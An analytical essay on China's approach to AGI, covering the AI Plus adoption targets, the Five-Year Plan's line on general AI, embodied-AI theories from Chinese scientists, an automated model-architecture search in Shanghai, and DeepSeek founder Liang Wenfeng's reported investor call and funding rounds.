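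An agent here is software that carries out tasks for its user, and a terminal is a device such as a computer or phone. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's plan for the terminal industry, *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025), sets goals of at least ten million AI computers, ten million AI phones and ten million other new AI devices by 2027.

The paragraph that sets the 70 per cent target doesn't specify whether it means 70 per cent of people, households, companies or devices. The official summary in English, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), uses the term "penetration rate" and doesn't specify either. If officials count people who own a phone with AI features, the ordinary replacement of old phones would achieve much of the target. If they count companies that use agents in their daily business,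 the target is far harder to meet. Under either count, China could meet it with models no more capable than those of 2025.

Local officials soon tried to beat the national dates for AI adoption. The western city of Chongqing planned to exceed 70 per cent by 2026 and 80 per cent by 2027, according to the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). Chongqing also has an institute for general AI, as Chan notes, but its leaders chose adoption to show they were ahead of the national schedule.

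### Does AI Plus contain targets for AGI?

Johnson's largest claim is that the State Council "codified AGI-linked targets" in AI Plus and effectively made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. He quotes the Chinese text on intelligent terminals and agents, the intelligent economy and society, foundation models for science, "AI-native enterprises", models and agents sold as services, and "human–machine symbiosis" in governance. None of these quotations contains 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), and the descriptions "AGI-linked" and "AGI-adjacent" are Johnson's own.

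At Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, told a panel on AI Plus that "you cannot find any words talking about AGI" in the policy. In Geopolitechs' transcript, *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, he says this reflects the government's greater emphasis on diffusion, not a failure to understand the importance of AGI. Chan also found no direct reference to AGI in the policy.

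Gong's qualification is fair. AI Plus is a plan for adoption, so the Chinese government had little reason to discuss AGI in it, whatever its views on the subject. The term's absence is therefore weak evidence about Beijing's wider ambitions, but strong evidence against the specific claim that AI Plus has targets for AGI.

Johnson similarly reads too much into a meeting that the industry ministry held in June 2025, concluding that it wrote AGI into "the operating system of national industrial strategy". Officials at the meeting called for coordinated development of 通用大模型 ("general large models") and models for particular industries. The first term shares the word 通用 ("general") with the Chinese term for AGI, but the contrast with industry models makes clear that it means the kind of model behind an ordinary chatbot, not AGI.

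He also cites the head of Alibaba, who has called AGI a certainty, as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable. But a chief executive can't speak for the Politburo, and Alibaba has its own reasons to talk about AGI.

Johnson still has a decent argument without these steps. He is right that Chinese planners see research and adoption as supporting each other, and that not every mention of factories is a rejection of frontier AI. AI Plus itself partly supports him. According to CSET's introduction to its translation of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the policy also encourages research along various AI paths and a better supply of computing power, data and talent. A government that funds all this could end up helping someone build AGI without making AGI its central aim.

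The sceptics' case has weaknesses too. One is that it rests on fewer independent sources than it seems to. Chan co-wrote *Full Stack*, the RAND report that sceptics often cite, and he relies on ChinaTalk for the point about the *People's Daily* article. In his newsletter, High Capacity, he summarises the RAND report as showing that state-backed labs such as the Shanghai AI Lab play a key role in basic research. So the sceptics don't deny that the state supports work at the frontier.

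Chan's wording has also become stronger. In February 2026 he wrote that Beijing doesn't seem focused on a race to AGI. In April he told a committee of Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" and that they want to use AI as a powerful technology (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). The evidence supports his February statement well, but the April one is harder to defend as it stands, because in March the government had put the exploration of general AI into its new Five-Year Plan.

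### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, treats AI as far more important than its predecessor did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. One of those mentions is of general AI, in a passage that Johanna Costigan translates as encouraging "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". In the same forum, Paul Triolo writes that the plan even aims to "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains that the subject got "less than half a sentence in a 140-page document".

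The ambitious translation of 通用人工智能, "artificial general intelligence", has more support here than it did in 2023. According to Triolo, the plan separately promotes agents, embodied intelligence and multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. The term in its modest sense usually refers to these technologies, which already exist in some form. Since the plan talks about exploring pathways towards 通用人工智能, the drafters probably meant AI more general than anything available in 2026, though they didn't commit themselves to human-level ability, let alone superintelligence. Costigan prefers "general-purpose", but she reads the passage similarly, as a sign that Beijing regards the goal as worthwhile and some years off.

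With the new wording, Beijing's current national plans no longer leave out general AI. Gong made his remarks about AI Plus in January and Chan published his essay in February, so neither had seen the final plan. Researchers who apply for state money can now quote a line from the country's main planning document, which gives them stronger support than a single Politburo sentence that ministries could interpret as they liked.

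But the passage contains no date or measure of success, while the adoption targets for the same period have both. The government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan concludes that AGI is important enough for a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. Some American labs, by contrast, expect transformative AI by 2028.

The plan's practical tools also favour existing products. Charles Sun, another contributor to the forum, points to government purchases of computing services and of Chinese-made technology. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic goods when officials compare bids. Sun writes that Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public contracts increasingly depend on such compatibility. Companies can respond to these incentives immediately, but no government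 purchases are tied to the plan's line about general AI.

Computing power could change that. Triolo reports that the plan raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a company could use to train frontier models. But Kendra Schaefer, also in the forum, describes the planned national computing network as a way to send work to partly idle data centres, and notes that Beijing wants to stop local officials from building badly planned ones. That fits Chan's view that the network is meant to make better use of scattered resources. Chan's case would be much weaker if Beijing built the very large clusters and reserved them for one or two labs.

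The plan still treats AI as a competition. Chorzempa finds military metaphors in it, including a call to "storm heavily fortified positions", and an aim to "win the strategic initiative". He compares its tone with that of the American AI Action Plan. Chinese planners describe the contest with other countries in terms of chips, industry and the spread of AI, and they don't present AGI as its goal.

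Official language about AI can be bold without changing that aim, as an article from May 2026 shows. Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank under the industry ministry, which had published a report discussing AGI openly that January. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an essay for the Party journal *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) writes that AI has reached "superhuman" performance in some fields and is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". His evidence is that leading models now get upgrades every few weeks instead of every few months and have grown much larger. "Self-evolution" may sound to an American reader like recursive self-improvement, but he says nothing in that passage about AI systems doing the research. His stated goal, taken from a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, is to seize the "commanding heights in AI industrial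 applications".

Yu also argues that factories will send high-quality data back to model developers, which will help models gain new abilities. Johnson similarly argues that adoption and frontier research reinforce each other. Heavy spending on applications could therefore speed up progress towards AGI even if the officials in charge never think about it.

Local governments have begun to write their own plans for the same five years. The Chongqing Municipal Government published its plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), on 31 July 2026. By 2030 the city aims to achieve major breakthroughs in core technologies, build a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan, and raise the adoption rate of intelligent terminals and agents above 90 per cent. The plan's opening goals do not include general AI.

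## Chinese scientists who think AGI needs a physical body

The Five-Year Plan's clause on general AI follows a list of technologies that includes embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the world through a robot or other machine. Some of China's most senior scientists think embodied AI is the way to general AI. Zhu Song-Chun has done the most to build an institution around that idea. He returned to China in 2020, after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and became the founding director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to the Jamestown Foundation, the city government and the national science ministry backed the institute.

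CSET studied the institute in 2023 and took its ambitions seriously because of Zhu's earlier work and the people he had hired. They included about 30 leading scientists who had studied at top American and British universities, several on US government programmes. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* adds that the institute has room for 1,000 staff and operates jointly with AI centres at Peking and Tsinghua universities, and that no other Chinese lab had so openly made AGI its only mission.

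Zhu calls his method "small data, big task". He thinks large language models do the reverse, using enormous amounts of data to perform small tasks. He wants a system that has common sense about objects and people, needs few examples, and can take on almost any task. VnExpress' *‘I have to do it’*, a profile of Zhu, quotes him comparing language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and AGI to a crow, which can work out how to reach food. Zhu helped start the approach he now rejects. BIGAI credits him with the world's first large annotated collection of images, the kind of resource that later made data-intensive methods successful.

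The institute's virtual child, Tong Tong, illustrates Zhu's idea. In remarks that Geopolitechs published in March 2026, he said that Tong Tong started in a small room with toys on a table and learned to pick them up and stack them. The researchers then added space to walk around, an apartment with a family and a washing machine, a kindergarten, and finally a town, where Tong Tong has to solve a problem by going back and forth between residents. Tong Tong's body and town exist only in software. Chinese researchers often count a simulated body as embodiment, but it is hard to know how much of Tong Tong's skill would transfer to a real kitchen.

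In March 2023 Zhu proposed to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government, that China should treat AGI as the "two bombs, one satellite" of the present era, referring to the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. He compared AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology and called it the strategic high ground of the next ten to twenty years, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*.

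Zhu's request is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American calls for a Manhattan Project, and it came more than a year before the congressional commission's. But outside researchers have found no programme on that scale, and his timeline of ten to twenty years is much longer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The Chinese state does fund some AGI research, through BIGAI, but this does not show that the leadership considers it as important as Zhu does.

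### AI and the city of Wuhan

Zhu is also chief scientist of a Peking University institute in Wuhan, an industrial city in central China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), a CSET study, describes two projects in the same high-tech zone there. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to supply AI to the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. Zhu's institute, which opened in 2022, is building a "large-scale social simulator" that combines data on individuals, groups and public services into a virtual society of millions of people, where officials could test policies. Zhu has suggested using it to monitor how people move around very large cities.

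Hannas and colleagues think both projects are also meant to help develop AGI. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but an AI system working in a city faces new problems every day. If it learns from them, it should become more useful and be given harder problems. The developers hope this cycle will eventually produce AGI, and the CSET researchers expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it succeeds. They add that the developers want to give the AI values in advance to guide what it explores and learns, in part to protect the Communist Party's priorities.

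The study gives better evidence of these hopes than of any learning. For example, it reports that Wuhan's AI computing centre was serving 300 companies by September 2024, but this shows demand for cloud computing rather than learning. City officials would have reasons to want a social simulator even if it never became more intelligent. The case for a national rollout rests largely on an institute's slogan about "serving the whole country" and on Wuhan's record as a testing ground for other programmes. The evidence of wider interest in the research is firmer, since China's main science foundation asked for work on such simulations in its 2025 funding guide.

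### How the loop is supposed to work

Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that projects like these belong to a wider pattern. In the writings and speeches of Chinese founders, academics and state-backed scientists, she finds the parts of a single loop in which AI improves by acting in the physical world. A robot learning to clear a table could go through it like this:

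1. A multimodal model takes in the camera's view and the instruction, and identifies a wet glass near the edge.
2. A world model, which predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action, estimates what will happen if the robot grips the glass lightly or firmly.
3. The robot chooses a light grip, and the glass slips.
4. The difference between the prediction and the result becomes training data. Engineers or automated software use it to adjust the models, and the robot tries again.

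Few people have described the whole loop in public. Zhipu's chief executive did so shortly before his company listed on the stock market, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has his own version. But Qian bases much of her case on people who discuss only one or two of the steps.

The scientists also order the steps differently. Zhang Bo, who began working on embodied AI at Tsinghua in the 1980s, expects language models to interact with people first, then AI agents to interact with the virtual world, and finally embodied AI to interact with the physical world. He objects to treating thought as separate from a body and its surroundings. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, also puts physical interaction last. He plans to reach it through a "fusion of generalist and expert", which combines broad models with specialised ones.

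Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world. But he expects large language models to remain the foundation for everything that follows, including robots, and an American lab could accept most of his view.

Qian believes these scientists are gaining influence in Beijing. Her most direct example is Zheng Nanning's briefing to the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng thinks a machine with AGI would not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. At a conference that July, he described a system that receives a broad goal, divides it into tasks, acts, and uses the results to refine its own behaviour. He may not have presented these views to the Politburo, and its members may not have agreed with them. The official account of the session doesn't mention AGI.

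She also points out that the new Five-Year Plan promotes "swarm intelligence", which Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua had included in a 2025 speech on AGI. That is weak evidence of influence, because the State Council had already listed swarm intelligence as a research topic in 2017.

### What limits the speed of each loop

In the software-only version of recursive self-improvement, AI writes code, runs an experiment, studies the result and tries again, all inside a data centre. The speed depends mainly on the supply of chips, the length of training runs and the work people must still do, such as choosing the problem. A lab with twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many experiments.

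Physical experience is harder to speed up. A robot that took 30 seconds for each attempt at clearing a table would make 2,880 attempts a day if it worked without a break. Beijing's city government plans to put about 10,000 embodied robots to work by 2027. If all of them did nothing but clear tables, they would make nearly 29 million attempts a day. But somebody has to build, power and repair the robots, and practice at clearing tables may not help a robot much with changing a tyre.

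Engineers can shorten the process by letting robots share what they learn over a network and by training them in simulations that run faster than real life. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) list shared learning among the theoretical advantages of embodied AI, but caution that it is hard to establish how well Chinese systems transfer skills from simulation to the real world. They also concede that giving AI a body won't automatically produce AGI and may only produce better robots.

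Supporters of the Chinese loop probably accept that it is slower because they think there is no shortcut, though Qian describes it as slower "by design". If they are right, software that improves itself in a data centre will eventually lack knowledge it needs about the physical world, and a lead in chips will be less decisive than Washington assumes. If the American labs are right, their AI could become a better researcher first and then solve robotics. The disagreement also helps explain why Chan found so few short timelines in China, since a scientist who thinks AGI depends on years of physical experience has little reason to forecast it for 2028.

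### How much agreement is there?

The best evidence for Qian's thesis is the number of people who have reached similar conclusions. Hannas and colleagues collected statements from about a dozen prominent Chinese scientists. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to develop sustainably. In an interview that CSET translated under the title *Mu-ming Poo*, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo predicted that language models and brain-inspired AI would converge within five years as the humanoid robot industry grew. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide to grading embodied intelligence in which the final level, G5, is AGI.

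Several of these scientists are connected through Tsinghua. Zhang Bo, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang all work or have worked there, its graduates have helped found 18 embodied AI companies, and BIGAI operates jointly with its AI centre. Colleagues can persuade one another of a good idea, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion reached independently. The views of Zhou in Shanghai, Zheng in Xi'an and Poo, who comes from neuroscience, are better evidence of convergence.

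Chinese developers also have no agreed path to AGI, as Qian acknowledges. DeepSeek works on multimodal models but shows no clear interest in robots. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate organisation from Zhu's institute, has predicted that world models will become the main route. Yet its chairman, Huang Tiejun, argues in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* that researchers have already found the path, which is to predict the next item in a sequence, as ordinary language models do, but with images and actions as well as words. Huang and Zhu both support embodied AI, but Huang wants to extend this method to robots, whereas Zhu rejects it as a route to real intelligence.

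Americans also work on the supposedly Chinese parts of the loop. Google DeepMind and the start-up World Labs are building world models, and Hannas and colleagues note that Western scientists increasingly see embodiment as a promising successor to current AI. Qian replies that many Chinese researchers value world models mainly as the brain for a later robot. This difference in emphasis may be real, but she exaggerates it by comparing American companies with a Chinese group that includes many professors. Chinese companies look much more like American ones. Qian herself reports that Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing heavily in coding agents.

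### The Shanghai system that designs models

Qian also claims that Chinese labs will build something close to recursive self-improvement without calling it that. Her main example is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab. In September 2025 it announced a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. It also announced that AI had discovered more than 100 new model architectures (arrangements of the calculations inside a model) in two days. The institute described the work in terms of AI Plus and its adoption targets, and didn't mention recursive self-improvement.

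Liu, Nan and colleagues had explained the architecture search in July 2025, in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. One part of the system uses a language model to pick a successful earlier design, propose a change and write the code. Another part trains a small model with the new design, and if the code fails, the system has to fix it. A third part analyses the results and stores the lessons for the next round. The researchers then retest the best designs in larger models. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of chip time, they counted 106 designs that they considered state of the art within linear attention, a family of designs meant to reduce the computing needed for long texts.

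This is real automation of AI research, but it falls well short of an intelligence explosion. The search produced new designs without improving the language models that ran it. A third of each design's score came from another language model's subjective judgment. The number of successful designs also rose in a straight line with computing time, whereas in an intelligence explosion each improvement would make the next one come faster. *AlphaGo Moment* presents the straight line as good news because it means that more computing power produces more discoveries, but it also means that China's shortage of chips would limit how many it can make.

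The researchers called the system "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and offered it as "a blueprint for self-accelerating AI systems". Qian is right about the wording of the September announcement, but the researchers had used this much bolder label for the same work two months earlier, in an English paper for other researchers. The difference suggests that Chinese labs adapt their wording to their audience, using the state's vocabulary at home and Silicon Valley's in technical papers. A follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), extends the automated search to training data and training algorithms, under the title "AI Accelerates AI".

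The label has since become more common in China too. In July 2026, Zhipu announced a plan that included AI training itself through "AI-to-AI self-play", according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November, Zhipu's co-founder was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. Qian's advice to watch what Chinese labs build as well as what they call it still holds. Her account of a distinctively Chinese theory of AGI fits the country's senior academics better than its companies.

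### A shortage of chips, or a conviction?

China can't buy enough advanced chips, which gives it a reason to favor a theory in which robots and factories matter more. Qian thinks the shortage encouraged the embodied theory, and that the theory developed together with the state's interest in applications and the scientists' genuine beliefs.

These beliefs predate the broad American export controls of October 2022. Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI decades earlier, and Zhu turned away from big data around 2012. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," he wrote to his mentor, according to VnExpress. A year before the controls, Hannas and Chang's *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021) described a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs by modelling human cognition. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found a significant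 body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI, although most of the papers were about routine applications.

The theory's popularity is more recent. The official measures that Hannas and colleagues list begin in May 2023, and the number of Chinese papers on embodied AI has risen since then. Chip scarcity may have contributed, but ChatGPT had also just shown that language models could give robots a more capable brain. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists labour shortages and rising wages among officials' other reasons for wanting robots, and mentions AGI only as a possible benefit. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, point to a sluggish economy and an ageing population. Provincial funding for robots is therefore poor evidence that officials believe in Zhu's route to AGI.

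A shortage of chips is probably not the main source of the theory that AGI needs a body. DeepSeek, one of the companies that most need chips, is not among the theory's keenest supporters. Researchers from other leading Chinese labs still described computing power as a bottleneck at a Beijing summit in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Robots also need chips. Shanghai's 2025 programme for general AI called for computing infrastructure to train them, and Beijing's plan for the industry calls for high-performance Chinese chips to run them.

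Zhu has adapted his argument to the chip shortage without changing his theory. In the January 2025 interview that Yuan wrote up, he complained of an American narrative that data, computing power and chips are insurmountable barriers for everyone else. He said it weakened other countries' confidence and raised the share prices of American technology companies. Two months later he warned against "chaotic investment" in AI and against following Western paths, according to *'Giving machines a heart'* (Cai, 2025). Officials who can't get enough Nvidia chips have good reason to welcome that message, but Zhu chose his path about a decade before the export controls.

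## DeepSeek and its founder's case for AGI before revenue

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, wants AGI as much as Zhu does, but he expects to reach it through language models and leaves robots until last. Unlike most Chinese AI researchers, he has a fortune, which he made at High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades with mathematical models. When High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek in May 2023, it announced that the company would work on human-level AI, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an article in the Chinese business publication Waves.

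In July 2024 Liang gave the same publication a rare interview, which ChinaTalk later translated. He told the journalist, Lily Yu, that "our destination is AGI", so DeepSeek had to study new model designs to get more ability out of limited resources. A company that only wanted to sell applications, he said, could copy the design of Meta's Llama models. He thought AGI could take two, five or ten years but would arrive in our lifetimes. DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap, so it was betting on mathematics and code, on multimodal models, and on language itself. Liang's range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it puts him close to ChinaTalk's definition of AGI-pilled.

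Yu asked Liang about Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist who believes in following the market. Liang called Zhu logically consistent but better suited to companies that make money fast. He was more critical of Chinese business as a whole, which he thought had spent thirty years making money and neglecting innovation. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, investors and large companies decided that the gap was too wide and turned to applications. He thought they had enough capital but lacked confidence. DeepSeek had no plans to raise money at the time, because its problem was the ban on advanced chips, but less than two years later Liang was asking investors for tens of billions of yuan.

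### A transcript that nobody has authenticated

On 20 May 2026 Liang spoke online for nearly four hours to the investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. A Chinese outlet called elsewhere published an edited version on 22 July, according to 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), and the state-owned financial outlet Yicai reported its contents the next day. Speech-recognition software produced the text, and according to a note at the top of the full Chinese transcript, neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified it either and that DeepSeek did not respond to questions.

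The transcript is probably genuine in substance. Two months before the leak, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) gave the same account of Liang's message, though it got some of the investors wrong. Liu's *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (2026) described the "four-hour meeting" in June. Beliūnas's *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (2026) adds that the pricing rule in the transcript fits a profit margin that DeepSeek published in 2025, but a forger could have looked that up. Liang's reaction is better evidence, since people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he suspended his next funding round partly out of frustration at the reports.

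The exact wording is less reliable. In one exchange, an investor asks whether DeepSeek will go on to build "general intelligence" once it has solved another problem, even though Liang has just called AGI the company's goal. Liang replies that building it by hand now would be tiring and labour-intensive, much as he had said about robots earlier in the meeting. Both speakers were probably talking about embodied intelligence, and the software or an editor got the word wrong. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of the discussion, uses "general intelligence" throughout the exchange. Comparing versions of the transcript can catch mistranslations but not a mistake like this one, because every version goes back to the same recording.

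### Sesame seeds and a watermelon

Liang has no doubt that AGI will be enormously valuable, so he would rather raise his chance of building it than win a larger share of today's market. He compares today's products to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon, and tells the investors that DeepSeek will pick up the seeds within reach but won't stop for them.

When the R1 model brought DeepSeek many new users around the Chinese New Year of 2025, the company made little effort to turn them into a business. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, it even considered closing its consumer products, but the users were too loyal. Businesses also pay to connect their software to DeepSeek's models through its application programming interface (API). Liang describes both kinds of customer as by-products. He says DeepSeek has to build the models anyway to reach AGI, and a few people can then run the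 API without sales staff.

Liang chooses research projects the same way. Video generation is a good business, but he thinks it has nothing to do with making AI more intelligent, so DeepSeek won't do it. He also rules out world models for now, although several scientists in the previous section consider them essential. TechNode reports that DeepSeek will still build multimodal models for its products. Liang regards image handling as a component of an AI system, much like search.

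Liang often talks about "restraint" (克制), by which he partly means that a company with few projects can give its researchers time. DeepSeek tries to keep assigned work below half of each employee's hours, leaving the rest for their own ideas, and people seldom work overtime. Liang accepts that many products remain unfinished as a result. Keeping his team together is the one interest he won't compromise, because he believes that if nobody leaves, DeepSeek will certainly build AGI sooner or later.

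Liang also argues that greedy companies lose. If one company plans to capture 5 per cent of the world's economic output through AI, a rival content with 1 per cent can beat it by offering the same service for less, and another that wants only 0.1 per cent can beat that rival. This continues until the share is too small to keep a company alive. Liang thinks that OpenAI initially believed it could monopolise the market, and that it will keep facing challengers who accept less.

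This only works if the challengers can offer the same service. If one lab built AI that improved itself rapidly and stayed ahead for good, nobody could undercut it, and a company that had shown restraint would have lost. American advocates of a race fear this outcome. Liang instead thinks AI will improve gradually and the leading models will eventually differ mainly in cost, how soon they arrive and how pleasant they are to use. His business strategy therefore depends on a forecast about AGI that many people in Washington would reject.

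### Giving the model away and charging for it

Anyone may download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them, so other companies could in principle take its API customers. Liang says other hosts run the models less efficiently and can't make money at DeepSeek's prices. He sets those prices so that a server pays for itself in about ten months. He considers five years a fair working life for an Nvidia chip, and over that time the server would earn about six times its price, which is the multiple he gives for DeepSeek's profit. He concedes that if he wanted a hundredfold profit, a host with much higher costs could undercut him, and releasing the models would then hurt his business.

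Liang presents DeepSeek's low price as a sacrifice, since he believes customers would use nearly as much at twice the price. But a higher price would also let other companies compete to host DeepSeek's models, which the current price prevents. The low price therefore also helps DeepSeek's business, which makes the company more likely to keep it but makes it weaker evidence of idealism. The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash* put the input price of V4-Pro at about one eleventh of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek had made that price permanent.

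### His figures on compute and his steps to AGI

Liang attributes nearly all of America's lead to computing power, a claim Reuters also highlighted from Yicai's account in a report carried by The Standard. He thinks Chinese and American labs draw on much the same pool of talent because chance largely decides which gifted students emigrate. In his view, researchers in China fall behind because they can run fewer experiments.

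Three of his figures appear in more than one version of the transcript:

- DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Beliūnas gives the same number, and the Chinese text adds that most of the chips had arrived in the previous month or two.
- Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the large internet companies were getting. ChinaTalk reports this too, along with a remark that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips.
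- The largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each word or piece of a word they produced. An investor repeats this number in The Low Down's translation. The Chinese text puts China's largest models in the tens of billions.

The American figure must be an estimate, because the leading American labs don't publish the size of their models. Two other figures appear only in the Chinese text and are less reliable. Liang estimates that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, not counting those needed for research. He also suggests that China has so far done the same work one or two years later with a twentieth of the computing power.

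Liang gives dates only for the steps the industry has already taken or is taking now, although Beliūnas advertises "an AGI roadmap with dates attached". The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents. Continual learning comes next, with no date. Liang explains continual learning by comparing AI with a new employee. After two months in the office, the employee knows who Xiao Wang is and can fetch him when asked. An AI system needs someone to tell it Wang's job, where he sits and how to approach him, and to tell it again for the next task. Liang believes that AI already outperforms people when it has full instructions, but can't replace them because nobody can supply full instructions all day.

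Once AI can learn continually, he expects it to help build its own successors. He doesn't expect a sudden jump at that point, though progress may speed up as AI accelerates AI research. He expects embodied intelligence to come last, when AI can do most of the work of developing it. The Low Down, TechNode and the Chinese reports all give this sequence. Putting recursive self-improvement in software before robotics is much closer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's expectations than to Zhu's. It also counts against Qian's idea of a distinctively Chinese loop through the physical world, at least for DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known abroad.

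When an investor asked how long AGI would take, Liang answered that China could match foreign models within a year or two using current methods, perhaps even in 2026, but that this would not be AGI. He was less specific than in 2024. He also admitted that no one had found a working method of continual learning.

DeepSeek's daily work looks more ordinary than its plan. Liang says that half of its core researchers are labelling data, which improves the current kind of model. Continual learning, the step he considers decisive, has no dedicated team and needs few chips. He compares the search for a method to a lucky dip that anyone may try. He may be right that the problem needs ideas more than resources, but that makes it hard to judge from DeepSeek's spending how seriously the company takes it.

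### What DeepSeek did with the money

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, after years of relying largely on High-Flyer's money. Liang himself supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan raised. According to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report that Reuters could not fully verify, other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, keep their money there for five years and accept no voting rights. The exception was China's national AI fund, which invested directly and received voting rights.

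The strongest evidence of Liang's sincerity is that he told investors revenue would come later, gave them no say in that decision, and put in more money than any of them.

His next funding round began in July. Fan and Li reported its suspension on 25 July, but it soon resumed. By the end of October DeepSeek had raised about twice its original target, and in November the new partners appeared in the company register. The figures below combine those in 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) and 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* that DeepSeek had not confirmed the sums for the later round.

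| | Round closed in June 2026 | Round closed in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Liang's own contribution | about 20 billion yuan | none reported |
| Tencent | about 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL, the battery maker, and its chairman | about 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | about 2 per cent | about 27 per cent |
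| Outside investors with votes | the national AI fund | none |

Liang told the May meeting that DeepSeek, unlike the old Bell Labs, must eventually support itself because the government would not give him a cent. Within weeks the national fund had invested nearly 1 billion yuan, and the later round brought in about 28 billion more from investors with state backing, including China Mobile and China Telecom. Those investors expect a return, so the money is not a grant. They have no votes, and 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the partnership arrangement. But ChinaTalk is right that Beijing can press a company in ways that don't depend on shares.

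Most of what DeepSeek has done since May fits Liang's priorities. In June it announced plans to at least double every department and become a "driving force" in AGI, according to Semafor. The Business Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least US$12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's best chips, ten times the allotment Liang mentioned in May. If his estimate is right, that is close to the number DeepSeek would need to train a model as large as America's biggest.

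He has been less consistent about staying focused. In May he hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price rather than make them. By July, Reuters had reported that DeepSeek was quietly hiring engineers to design its own chip for running models, as The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek reportedly to raise fresh capital at $74 billion valuation* (2026) recounts. Rapid hiring will also strain a company that prided itself on having no formal structure. Liang told the investors that he was already creating departments and that some would need a strict hierarchy.

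Listing on the stock market is a bigger change. Liang once said he was in no hurry to list, according to 刘. In September he hired a former venture capitalist as DeepSeek's first chief financial officer, and the company was aiming for a Shanghai listing in early 2027. His stake fell from 81.65 to 67.4 per cent between June and November, according to calculations from the company register in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). He still has control, but after a listing he would have to answer to public shareholders. An investor raised this in May, and Liang replied that DeepSeek could satisfy both aims.

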